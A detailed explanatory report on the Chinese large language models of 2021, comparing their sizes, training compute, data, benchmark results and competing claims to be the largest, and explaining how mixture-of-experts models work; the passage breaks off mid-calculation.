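# China's 2021 large language models: PanGu-α, Wu Dao 2.0, M6, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

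## The race to build a Chinese GPT-3

In 2021, five Chinese groups announced language models at least as large as GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had described the year before. Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α in April. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, followed with Wu Dao 2.0 in June, and the server maker Inspur with Yuan 1.0 in September. Alibaba expanded its M6 series to ten trillion parameters in October, and Baidu announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December. Most of these models were announced as the largest of some kind. A model's size is distinct from the amount of training it has had, and neither determines how well it performs, but the publicity of 2021 often conflated the three.

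### GPT-3 as the yardstick

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and in 2021 their count was the usual measure of a model's size. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Brown, Mann and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that they trained it on 300 billion tokens.

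Their main result concerned how people could use such a model. The standard method until then was fine-tuning: taking a finished model and training it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues did no further training at all. In zero-shot tests they gave GPT-3 only an instruction, and in few-shot tests they put a number of worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, better than fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. It had plain weaknesses too. Asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. But the team had trained eight models, from 125 million parameters upwards, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with size. That trend was the argument for building bigger. (Chinese leaderboards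 use one of these terms more loosely: the FewCLUE benchmark counts as "few-shot" a model that has trained on the handful of examples.)

GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters to process every token. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Developers can therefore add a huge number of parameters with little extra computation per token, so training a sparse model with a trillion parameters is not the same achievement as training a dense model of that size.

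Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, ties size and text together. As a dense model reads a token, each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

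For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10^23, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number performed in a day at a million billion per second. The formula omits the attention step, which usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total computation in models of this kind. For a sparse model, it includes only the parameters active on each token.

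PanGu-α had 18% more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, put its training compute at 796 petaflop/s-days, which works out to about 22% of GPT-3's.

### Reasons to build, and the first attempts

GPT-3 was of limited use in China because 93% of its training text, by word count, was English and OpenAI had not released its parameters. *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020) gave both facts as the reason for training a Chinese model. Four months later, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gave nearly the same reason, adding that OpenAI offered only limited access through its API, the online interface through which outside programs send requests to a model. OpenAI did not offer the API in China at all. According to Ding and Xiao, this caused anxiety, and one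 BAAI expert warned in an official video that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource.

Large collections of Chinese text were also scarce. Zeng and colleagues knew of three above 100 gigabytes, the largest of which held about 300. For GPT-3, OpenAI had 570 gigabytes of filtered text from its main web source alone, so any team that wanted to build a Chinese equivalent first had to assemble its own dataset.

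Tsinghua University and BAAI released CPM in December 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 100 gigabytes of text. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and earlier models had mostly processed it one character at a time. The CPM team built a vocabulary of both characters and whole words. Training took two weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. The published batch size and number of steps imply about 60 billion training tokens and 11 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 0.3% of GPT-3's.

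CPM's results were uneven. The team tested it zero-shot by writing out each possible answer as a sentence and picking the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one the model predicted best. It sorted news headlines into four possible topics with 70% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. It scored 44% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where always answering "neutral" would have scored about 37%. Its written answers to questions about a passage rambled, and only 1.3% of its zero-shot answers matched the reference exactly. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with 109 and 334 million parameters. On two of the three classification tests, these scored almost the same, while the largest model did clearly better. They took this as a sign that gains appear beyond some threshold of size. Three models are thin evidence for a threshold, but the result encouraged further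 work. The team released the code and the parameters.

In March 2021 BAAI grouped CPM with three other models as Wu Dao 1.0. *China's GPT-3?* (He, 2021), an article on the news site Synced, lists the four models: Wen Yuan (CPM, 2.6 billion parameters); Wen Lan, for images and text (1 billion); Wen Hui, for language and reasoning (11.3 billion); and Wen Su, for biological molecules. More than 100 scientists from several universities and institutes took part. The article calls Wen Yuan China's largest language model ever, although Wen Hui was more than four times its size.

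Alibaba's PLUG followed on 19 April with 27 billion parameters, a record that lasted one week. According to the *PLUG* project notes, Alibaba's engineers first trained an encoder, the half of a network that reads text, and then added a half that writes it. They reported results after fine-tuning on CLUE, the main Chinese benchmark for language understanding, and let people apply to download the model. They had planned to train for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, but Ding and Xiao found that the engineers cut this to 35 days, or roughly 427 petaflop/s-days.

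### Eight releases and their records

The table gives the sequence, with most of the dates and hardware from Ding and Xiao. The date for Yuan 1.0 is its public launch, as given in an Inspur press release. The claims for Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan come from their builders' papers, *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) and *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Wu Dao 2.0 has no such paper, so its date and the claim, which is in BAAI's words, come from *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021).

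| Date | Model | Builder | Parameters | Type | Chips | "Largest" claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2020 | CPM | Tsinghua, BAAI | 2.6 billion | Dense | 64 Nvidia V100 | Zhang and colleagues: "the largest Chinese pretrained language model" |
| Mar 2021 | Wu Dao 1.0 | BAAI and partners | Up to 11.3 billion (four models) | Dense | Nvidia V100 and A100 | He, of Wen Yuan: "China's largest-ever pretraining language model" |
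| 19 Apr 2021 | PLUG | Alibaba | 27 billion | Dense | Nvidia A100 (128 planned) | Headline cited by Ding and Xiao: "largest pre-trained language model in the Chinese community" |
| 26 Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University, Recurrent AI | 207 billion | Dense | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | Zeng and colleagues: "the largest Chinese PLM" (pretrained language model) |
| 1 Jun 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI and partners | 1.75 trillion | Sparse | Supercomputers and GPUs | Du, quoting BAAI: "China's first" and "the world's largest ever" |
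| 28 Sep 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245.7 billion | Dense | 2,128 GPUs, maker not stated | Wu and colleagues: "the current largest singleton language model" |
| 8 Oct 2021 | M6-10T | Alibaba | 10 trillion | Sparse | 512 Nvidia V100 | None in Ding and Xiao, who credit it with a new training method |
| 23 Dec 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | Dense | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 | Sun and colleagues: "the largest Chinese dense pre-trained model so far" |

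Which model was the largest depended on which kinds of model were counted. PLUG was the largest Chinese language model only if M6 was excluded. M6, which Alibaba had also helped to build, had reached 100 billion parameters in March, but it was sparse and handled images as well as text. From June to September, PanGu-α could be called the largest dense Chinese model and Wu Dao 2.0 the largest model of any kind. Inspur introduced Yuan 1.0 as the largest language model in the world, though it had a seventh as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0. In their paper, Wu and colleagues narrowed the claim to "singleton" models, their word for dense ones.

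There were fair technical reasons to treat dense models as a separate category, though the researchers who gave them had built dense models themselves. Wu and colleagues point out that the experts inside a sparse model had at most about 10 billion parameters each, and that to their knowledge nobody had yet applied such a model to zero-shot or few-shot work, which GPT-3 was famous for. Sun and colleagues add that sparse models had not yet outperformed dense ones.

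Western laboratories were releasing large models in the same months. In January 2021, Google introduced Switch Transformer, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a count BAAI set out to beat. Hua Ling (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a report for *Science and Technology Daily*, presents Wu Dao 2.0 as breaking Google's record. In August, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, a dense model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 and fewer than PanGu-α.

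Yuan lost its world record on 11 October, thirteen days after its launch in Beijing, when Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021) announced a model with 530 billion parameters, built with the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft called it "monolithic", which again means dense, so it was in the same category as Yuan and more than twice the size. It was trained on 270 billion tokens, which by the rule of six comes to about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Going by the time stamps, iNEWS's *245.7 billion parameters! The world's largest AI massive model "Source 1.0" released* (2021), a machine-translated article that renders Yuan as "Source", appeared 44 minutes after Microsoft's post. Later that month Inspur headed its English press release "One of the World's Largest Language Models".

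Microsoft was no more careful when it said that Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as the largest existing model of its type. That is right for GPT-3 or Jurassic-1, but the model had only 2.6 times as many parameters as PanGu-α and 2.2 times as many as Yuan 1.0.

Yuan was the largest dense Chinese model until 23 December, when Baidu's paper on ERNIE 3.0 Titan appeared. DeepMind's Gopher, a dense model announced two weeks earlier, was larger than Titan, with 280 billion parameters, and the sparse Chinese model M6-10T had 38 times as many parameters as Titan. Inspur's white paper *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书*, dated August 2022, still describes Yuan as the largest Chinese singleton (dense) model, eight months after Titan passed it.

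### What the builders had to prove

The companies had products to promote. PanGu-α was trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's MindSpore software spread the work across them, and the company's team made the software's tools for doing this freely available. Few others had a comparable demonstration. Only three of the 26 Chinese models in Ding and Xiao's survey came with an explicit statement that they were built without Nvidia's chips. Baidu's researchers similarly stressed that they had trained Titan with PaddlePaddle, the company's own machine-learning software. Ding and Xiao interpret this emphasis on domestic technology partly as national feeling and partly as advertising.

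Inspur sells servers, so it had a commercial interest in large models. In its social responsibility report for 2021, Inspur (2022) lists Yuan among the results of a strategy built on "large computing power and large models". A later brochure, Inspur's *OGAI* (2023), states that a model's ability rises with the compute used to train it, and that the demand for huge computing installations is the biggest challenge in developing one. Customers could meet that demand by buying Inspur's machines. The research paper also fits this interest, since Wu and colleagues chose the number and width of Yuan's layers partly to keep a large cluster busy.

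Alibaba's motive is more a matter of inference. It trained PLUG on its own cloud service, and it advertised fast training of extremely large models on modest resources, in M6-10T's case 512 chips for ten days. A company that rents out computing has reason to show that it can train such models efficiently.

BAAI, which had no hardware to sell, wanted to build a reputation. The institute opened in November 2018 with sponsorship from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing authorities. Du, who attended its 2021 conference, found that its senior people saw it as China's OpenAI and could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI. Du also observed that big numbers attract attention, which helps with hiring and finding business partners. Huang Tiejun, who headed the institute, gave another reason, which was that only the few biggest and best models would ever reach the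 market.

State support went well beyond BAAI's budget. Some of BAAI's core members had worked on the national supercomputing projects, and according to Du this helped them get time on China's supercomputers for Wu Dao. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, a government-sponsored institute founded in March 2018, contributed to two of the five flagship models. It helped develop PanGu-α, and for Titan it supplied computing on its own Ascend chips alongside Baidu's Nvidia cluster. Four of its researchers co-wrote the Titan paper, and one of them, Wei Zeng, has the same name as the first author of the PanGu-α paper.

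Ding and Xiao see this as a change in how the Chinese government funds research. It had mostly awarded grants through the National Natural Science Foundation, but now state-sponsored laboratories pooled money, staff and machines from government, universities and companies, and often built the models themselves. However, their survey lists no state laboratory among the developers of PLUG, M6-10T or Yuan 1.0.

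## The dense models: PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are dense, so their parameter counts can be compared directly with GPT-3's, but their test results are harder to compare. Huawei's team published no benchmark scores for the full-size PanGu-α, Inspur's leaderboard entries were 13-billion-parameter models, and Baidu tested Titan before its training had finished.

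### PanGu-α

Zeng and colleagues trained three versions of PanGu-α, with 2.6, 13.1 and 207 billion parameters. They began with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. About 715 gigabytes of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 299 gigabytes from e-books. The team dropped web pages with less than 60% Chinese characters or more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words. They used other programs to remove spam, low-quality pages and near-duplicates. To choose between sets of filtering rules, they trained a small model on a sample of the text filtered by each set, and kept the rules whose model had the lower perplexity on a set of good writing.

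The largest model's parameters took up about 750 gigabytes, while each chip had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The engineers therefore split the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers and assigned each stage to one server. Within a server, they divided each layer's matrices into eight slices, one per chip. Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips, and 16 copies, each processing different text, used all 2,048 chips. To save more memory, the software discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when the backward pass needed them. Recomputation adds a forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

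Midway through training, the team moved half of the chips to other experiments. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was still falling when the run ended. Zeng and colleagues call their models "under-trained".

It is less clear how much text the largest model had processed by then. The usual figure of about 40 billion tokens agrees with a calculation by Wu and colleagues, who put PanGu-α's training at 796.3 petaflop/s-days. They counted eight operations per parameter per token, which implies 43 billion tokens. Ding and Xiao give the same compute figure, so theirs is probably not independent evidence. Zeng and colleagues' published settings seem to imply almost ten times as many tokens. They list 260,000 training steps on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 2,048 beside the first half of the steps and 1,024 beside the second. If those numbers are sequences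 per step, the total is 409 billion tokens. But they also match the number of chips used in each half, so they may be chip counts instead. A table of training settings on Huawei's Ascend website gives batch sizes for GPT-3, Gopher and several other models but leaves PanGu-α's blank.

The published data mix does not settle how many tokens PanGu-α was trained on. Multiplying the tokens in each source by the number of passes over it gives about 318 billion, but those passes are inconsistent with the stated shares of the mix. The e-books imply a total of about 104 billion tokens, and the public datasets about 920 billion. A total of 409 billion would mean PanGu-α was trained on more text than GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own assessment of its training. A total near 40 billion is more likely, though the paper does not confirm it. With that total, the rule of six gives about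 600 petaflop/s-days, or 16% of GPT-3's compute. The higher figure of 22% comes from counting recomputation for PanGu-α but not for GPT-3.

Apart from the training loss, the only measurement of the 207-billion-parameter model is its perplexity on held-out text, which was 15.59, against 17.69 for the 13-billion version and 19.33 for the smallest. The models differed in training data as well as size. The held-out text came from Common Crawl, which made up 63% of the large model's training mix but only 10% of the mix for the two smaller ones, so the large model had trained more on that kind of text.

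The largest version in the benchmark tables has 13 billion parameters. It beat the 2.6-billion version by about three points on average, though it was slightly worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also improved when given worked examples. On WebQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 5% with no examples to 31% with eight.

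Zeng and colleagues show sample texts from the full-size model. They considered roughly 90% of its poems, couplets, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but do not describe how they counted. They concede that its long answers contain irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. One answer about training a cat includes a warning against hot water on the grounds that cats tolerate heat well and are therefore easily hurt.

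### Yuan 1.0

To keep their cluster busy, Inspur's engineers preferred wide layers, which give each chip more computation per exchange of data, and avoided having too many layers, which leaves chips waiting for one another. When a model runs as a chain of stages, the waiting time as a fraction of the ideal working time is roughly

(number of stages − 1) / (number of small batches per step)

Yuan's 76 layers were split into 38 stages, and each training step sent 480 small batches through them, so the formula gives 37/480, or about 8%. Overall, the 2,128 GPUs ran at 45% of their theoretical peak. The team filtered about 850 terabytes of data down to 5 terabytes of Chinese text and trained the model on 180 billion tokens, without using any text twice.

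Wu and colleagues credit Yuan with 4,095 petaflop/s-days of training compute, against 3,640 for GPT-3. These figures count different things. Inspur's software also recomputed intermediate results to save memory, and the team included that work by multiplying parameters and tokens by eight. OpenAI's figure uses six. Counted in the same way as GPT-3's, Yuan's compute is

6 × 245.73 billion × 180 billion ≈ 2.65 × 10^23 operations

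This is about 3,070 petaflop/s-days, or 16% less than GPT-3's. The recomputation kept the chips busy but added nothing to what the model learned.

Wu and colleagues also compare training losses: 1.64 for Yuan, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α. These figures are weak evidence that Yuan is the best of the three, because loss is averaged per token and the amount of text in a token varies between models. A model with a loss of 2.0 on tokens that average two characters has a loss of 1.0 per character, so it predicts text better than a model with a loss of 1.5 on single characters. GPT-3's tokens are mostly English words and pieces of words, while PanGu-α and Yuan were trained on Chinese text, each with its own vocabulary.

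The choice of text matters too, because each team measured the loss on its own training data. PanGu-α's perplexity of 15.59 on held-out text corresponds to a loss of 2.75, which is 0.26 higher than its training loss. That gap, within a single model, is nearly three times the gap between Yuan and GPT-3. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, avoided the vocabulary problem by measuring bits per byte of text instead.

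Two 13-billion-parameter Yuan models took first place on the ZeroCLUE and FewCLUE leaderboards. One was a standard language model, which uses only the text before each token. The other was a "prefix" model, which can also use the text after a token within the prompt. The prefix model did better after fine-tuning, and the standard one did better zero-shot. Inspur used the standard design for its 245-billion-parameter model because fine-tuning a model that large would have cost too much.

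On the ZeroCLUE tasks for which Wu and colleagues give exact scores for both models, the large model was hardly better than the small one. It scored 86.9% on judging product reviews, against the small model's 88.1%, 57.2% against 57.0% on sorting news by topic, and 48.0% against 47.5% on sorting scientific papers by subject. The large model had 19 times as many parameters and took more than 11 times as much compute to train, but the small model was trained on more text, 300 billion tokens.

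On the product reviews, the method of choosing an answer from the model's probabilities affected accuracy far more than model size did. With the plain method, the large model scored 54.3%, barely better than guessing. The team then divided each label's probability by its probability after an empty text, which corrects for labels that are common in general, and expanded each label into five synonyms. These two changes raised the score to 86.9%.

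The large Yuan model did better at writing out answers. On WebQA, it averaged 40.5 across two measures of correctness, against 30.7 for Baidu's earlier ERNIE 3.0 and 9.8 for a model labelled only "PanGu-α". The scores show that this was the 13-billion-parameter version, so we can't tell from this comparison how Yuan would have done against the full-size PanGu-α.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise Yuan's writing. They picked 24 of its texts (couplets, poems, news articles, stories and dialogues), paired them with human ones and asked people which was which. In 83 valid questionnaires, people were right 49.16% of the time, about the same as guessing. For news articles the figure was 42%, so readers mistook the machine's article for the human one more often than not.

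The test was small, and it partly measured taste, because most of those interviewed afterwards had picked the text they thought was better and assumed a human wrote it. In one pair, the human text came from a Chinese translation of *Moby-Dick*, and only 41% picked it as human. The texts were also short, at about 300 tokens for news and stories and 10 to 20 for the rest. The team found that Yuan began to repeat itself in articles of more than 1,000 characters.

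### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Titan is a 260-billion-parameter version of ERNIE 3.0, a 10-billion-parameter model that Baidu introduced in July 2021. Nearly all of Titan's parameters are in one shared network, with two small networks on top, one for understanding text and one for generating it. Sun and colleagues found that the same division of work did not suit both Baidu's Nvidia chips and Peng Cheng Laboratory's Ascend chips. Rebalancing the layers for the Ascend cluster more than doubled its speed while using 22% more chips.

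The team trained Titan on 4 terabytes of text, both to predict the next word and to do other tasks. In one task, they paired a fact from a knowledge graph (a database of relations such as "X is the capital of Y") with an encyclopedia sentence about the same fact. They hid either the relation or some of the words in the sentence, and the model had to fill in what was missing.

Titan's training included two new tasks. To make its text more "credible", the team took two million real paragraphs, had ERNIE 3.0 write continuations of their openings, and trained Titan to tell the real paragraphs from the generated ones. Titan could then rank its own drafts and discard the worst. This can catch repetition and contradiction, but a fluent false statement could still pass. To make the text "controllable", the team put labels for genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length in front of half the training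 samples, so that users could later ask for the same attributes.

Sun and colleagues tested Titan on 68 datasets and report new records. They note that all the results come from an "insufficiently pre-trained model" that was still in training, but do not say how many tokens it had processed.

After fine-tuning, Titan was only slightly better than ERNIE 3.0, which had 4% as many parameters. One sentiment test rose from 86.00% to 86.32%, one legal test rose from 81.10 to 81.12, and another sentiment test stayed at 97.70%. The zero-shot gains were much larger, as the table shows. The WebQA and CMRC2018 scores are averages of the scores for exact matches and for partial overlap with the right answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The figures are from Sun and colleagues, except those for the 13-billion-parameter Yuan model, which are from Wu and colleagues.

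| Zero-shot task | ERNIE 3.0, 10 billion | PanGu-α, 13 billion | Yuan, 13 billion | Yuan 1.0, 245 billion | Titan, 260 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA (general knowledge) | 30.74 | 9.80 | – | 40.47 | 45.27 |
| CMRC2018 (questions on a passage) | 16.61 | 10.37 | – | 27.38 | 30.41 |
| CMRC2017 (missing words) | 56.66 | 38.90 | – | – | 74.63 |
| Eprstmt (product reviews) | – | – | 88.13 | 86.88 | 88.75 |
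| Tnews (news topics) | – | – | 57.01 | 57.19 | 57.83 |
| Csldcp (scientific subjects) | – | – | 47.53 | 48.02 | 50.97 |

With enough labelled examples, a 10-billion-parameter model already scored close to the best. The larger model had a greater advantage when there were no examples, because a model then has to rely on what it learned in training.

Some of the zero-shot gains, however, came from the test method. On an idiom test, Titan scored 86.21% against 77.78% for ERNIE 3.0, but Sun and colleagues credit much of this to an algorithm that prevents the same idiom from filling two blanks. Without it, Titan scored 77.32%. They also compared eight ways of scoring answers on five tasks, and on four of them the headline result is the best of the eight on the same data, which tends to make a model look better than it is. For CMRC2017, they restricted Titan's answers to words in the passage,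 whereas PanGu-α had to generate the word freely.

The paper compares Titan with GPT-3 on one benchmark, CKBQA-sub. The team made it from a set of Chinese factual questions by removing those that required background knowledge of China, and translated the rest into English for GPT-3. Titan answered 22.84% correctly and GPT-3 14.76%. Annotators also rated answers and other texts from both models on a scale from 0 to 2. Titan averaged 1.66 for coherence and 1.09 for accuracy, against 1.07 and 0.72 for GPT-3. On reasoning questions, both were usually wrong, with accuracy ratings of 0.37 for Titan and 0.30 for GPT-3.

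### Too many parameters for the text

In 2022, DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training text. It recommended about 20 tokens per parameter and tested this with a model called Chinchilla. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, Yuan had 0.7, and PanGu-α had 0.2 if the figure of 43 billion tokens is right. By the Chinchilla rule, Yuan's compute would have suited a model of about 47 billion parameters trained on 940 billion tokens. Inspur's 13-billion-parameter models had 23 tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's recommendation, which may help explain why they kept up with the larger Yuan model.

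Developers now routinely train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The change came quickly in China. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Baichuan trained its Baichuan 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 2.6 trillion tokens, which is at least 200 tokens per parameter.

The last two columns of this table are calculations, and the compute follows the rule of six throughout.

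| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | About 43 billion (uncertain) | 0.2 | 600 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245.7 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 3,070 |
| Yuan, small versions | 12.9 billion | 300 billion | 23 | 270 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | Not stated | – | – |
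| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3,610 |
| Baichuan 2, larger version | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 200 | 2,350 |

GLM-130B was an early test of giving a smaller model more training. Its builders, Zeng, Liu and colleagues, cited the Chinchilla study and aimed to process as much text as they could in 60 days on 768 Nvidia A100 chips. With half of Titan's parameters, it beat Titan's zero-shot scores on all 12 Chinese datasets they tried. The average margin was 24% on the seven from CLUE and 13% on the five from FewCLUE.

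GLM-130B may have outscored Titan for reasons besides more training text. It learned by filling in blanks, which its team thinks may have helped with its largest gains, on two reading tests. About 5% of its training used tasks with written instructions, though none were in Chinese. Titan's published scores also came from an unfinished version of the model.

### What outsiders could use

Zeng and colleagues wrote in April 2021 that they were looking for a way to give others access to PanGu-α. The smaller versions became available, but OpenI's *PanGu-α Introduction*, a guide on Peng Cheng Laboratory's code-hosting site, lists no file size or checksum for the 200-billion-parameter model. Running that model would have taken 64 Ascend chips, compared with eight for the smaller versions. The papers on Yuan and Titan do not offer the full models for download. Because Titan was too expensive for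 most uses, Baidu's team trained five small models to imitate it, the largest with about 110 million parameters.

In 2022, Zeng, Liu and colleagues counted all three among the large models that the public could not use or could use only through limited APIs. They let anyone download their own model, GLM-130B, and compressed it enough to run on four consumer graphics cards.

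## The trillion-parameter models: M6 and Wu Dao 2.0

Alibaba's M6-10T (ten trillion parameters) and BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0 (1.75 trillion) were far larger than any dense model of 2021 because they were sparse. Alibaba explained how it trained M6-10T but measured only how well the model predicts data similar to its training data. BAAI published no paper or test results for the full Wu Dao 2.0.

### How expert routing works

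Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A sparse model replaces that single network with many, called experts, which have the same shape but different parameters.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *M6-T*, set out the routing in Alibaba's models. A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x. A small trained matrix, the gate, turns x into one score per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, usually one or two, and converts their scores into weights that add up to one. Only those experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the weights:

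output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + pₖEₖ(x)

Here E₁(x) is the output of the first chosen expert and p₁ is its weight.

An expert consists mainly of two matrices. In a typical M6 model, one expands the token's 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and the other reduces them back to 1,024, which takes 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 8.4 million parameters. A layer with 512 experts has 4.3 billion parameters, but if k is one, each token passes through only 8.4 million of them. Doubling the number of experts adds another 4.3 billion parameters, but each token still passes through one expert. The only extra work is computing 512 more scores, which takes about half a million multiplications.

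The savings in arithmetic come with other costs. All the experts have to be in memory, spread over many chips, so every layer sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and then collects the results. Too many tokens may also go to the same expert. Developers therefore set a limit:

tokens per expert = k × (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × 1.25

The capacity factor of 1.25, Alibaba's usual setting, gives each expert room for 25% more tokens than an even split would. Tokens over the limit skip the experts in that layer, and experts with unused capacity process blank padding.

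Google's designs added a penalty during training to spread tokens evenly across experts. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with and without the penalty for 500,000 steps. It did slightly worse with the penalty, reaching a perplexity of 9.97 on product captions, compared with 9.72 without it. The number of experts per token mattered more. Using two experts instead of one reduced the perplexity from 9.72 to 8.77, and using four reduced it to 8.28, but this took more computation.

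### M6, from ten billion parameters to one trillion

Alibaba's series began in March 2021 with models for pictures as well as text. For *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) collected 60 million images and 292 gigabytes of text (about 112 billion tokens) from encyclopedias, forums, web pages and product descriptions. They cut each picture into patches and converted these into the same form as words so that one network could process both. The model learned to restore missing text and write captions.

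| Version | Date | Parameters | Experts per layer | Chips | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6-10B | Mar 2021 | 10 billion | None (dense) | Not stated | Questions about pictures, captions, perplexity |
| M6-100B | Mar 2021 | 100 billion | 1,024 | 128 Nvidia A100 | Perplexity, training speed |
| M6-T | May 2021 | 1.003 trillion | 960 | 480 Nvidia V100 | Perplexity during training |
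| M6-10T | Oct 2021 | 10.05 trillion (calculated) | 10,240 | 256, then 512 Nvidia V100 | Perplexity |

M6-100B had the same depth and width as the team's base model, which had 327 million parameters. Nearly all of its additional parameters came from experts. Lin and colleagues report no task results for M6-100B, but they did test the dense M6-10B. Human raters judged 74.7% of its answers to 200 questions about pictures correct, compared with 71.0% for the base model.

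The two large versions can be compared on log perplexity, for which lower is again better. The sparse model reached 2.297. The dense one reached 2.253 but took about twice as long, even though it had a head start from earlier training on plain text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote and promise a fuller comparison. On these figures, a sparse model with 100 billion parameters predicted about as well as a dense one with 10 billion and was quicker to train.

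Two months later Yang and colleagues reached one trillion parameters with M6-T. They also found a faster way to use several experts per token. Picking the two or four highest-scoring experts from a single list slows training because the search for the highest score must be repeated. They instead divided the experts into groups, each with its own gate, and used the highest-scoring expert from each group. At one trillion parameters, the model with groups learned about five times as fast as the one without.

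Full-size training was unstable, and the team had to halve the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and start from weights a tenth of the normal size. They trained the grouped model for only 30,000 steps, citing limited computing power and unreliable systems. At the stated eight samples per chip, that is about 115 million pairs of pictures and texts, slightly less than one pass through the 125 million in Alibaba's collection.

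Yang and colleagues also compared ungrouped models with 100 billion, 250 billion and one trillion parameters, and the larger ones predicted the training data better. They describe the models as using similar amounts of computation. But in the listed settings, the trillion-parameter model has fewer than twice as many experts as the 100-billion-parameter one, and each expert is five times as wide. Wider experts require more computation per token, so the extra parameters may not account for the whole gain.

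### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, describe a model with 48 layers, each with 10,240 experts that expand a token from 1,024 numbers to 9,984 and back. That gives the advertised size:

48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 10.05 trillion parameters

They sorted the experts into 80 groups per layer but do not report how many parameters the model used on each token.

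Even at two bytes per parameter, the model's parameters would fill 20 terabytes, and training needs several times that space. 512 V100 chips have at most 16 terabytes of memory in total. The engineers therefore kept part of the model in the host computers' ordinary memory and copied it to the chips when needed. Copying was so slow that each training step took about 180 seconds.

Lin and colleagues avoided this delay for most of the steps by training the model in two stages, a method they call "Pseudo-to-Real". In the first stage, all 48 layers shared one set of weights. The model still computed all 48 layers, but it had only about 209 billion distinct parameters, which fitted on 256 chips without any copying. Each step took 14 seconds. In the second stage, each layer received its own copy of the shared weights, which brought the total to ten trillion parameters, and further training made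 the copies different.

The team reports 15,000 steps in about ten days, or 864,000 seconds, without saying how many belonged to each stage. The step times allow an estimate. If n steps trained the full model, then

14 × (15,000 − n) + 180 × n = 864,000

and n is about 3,900. The other 11,100 steps, nearly three quarters of the total, trained the shared version and took less than two days.

The total compute was also modest for a model of this size. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, so 512 of them running at full speed for ten days would perform

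512 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 864,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 operations

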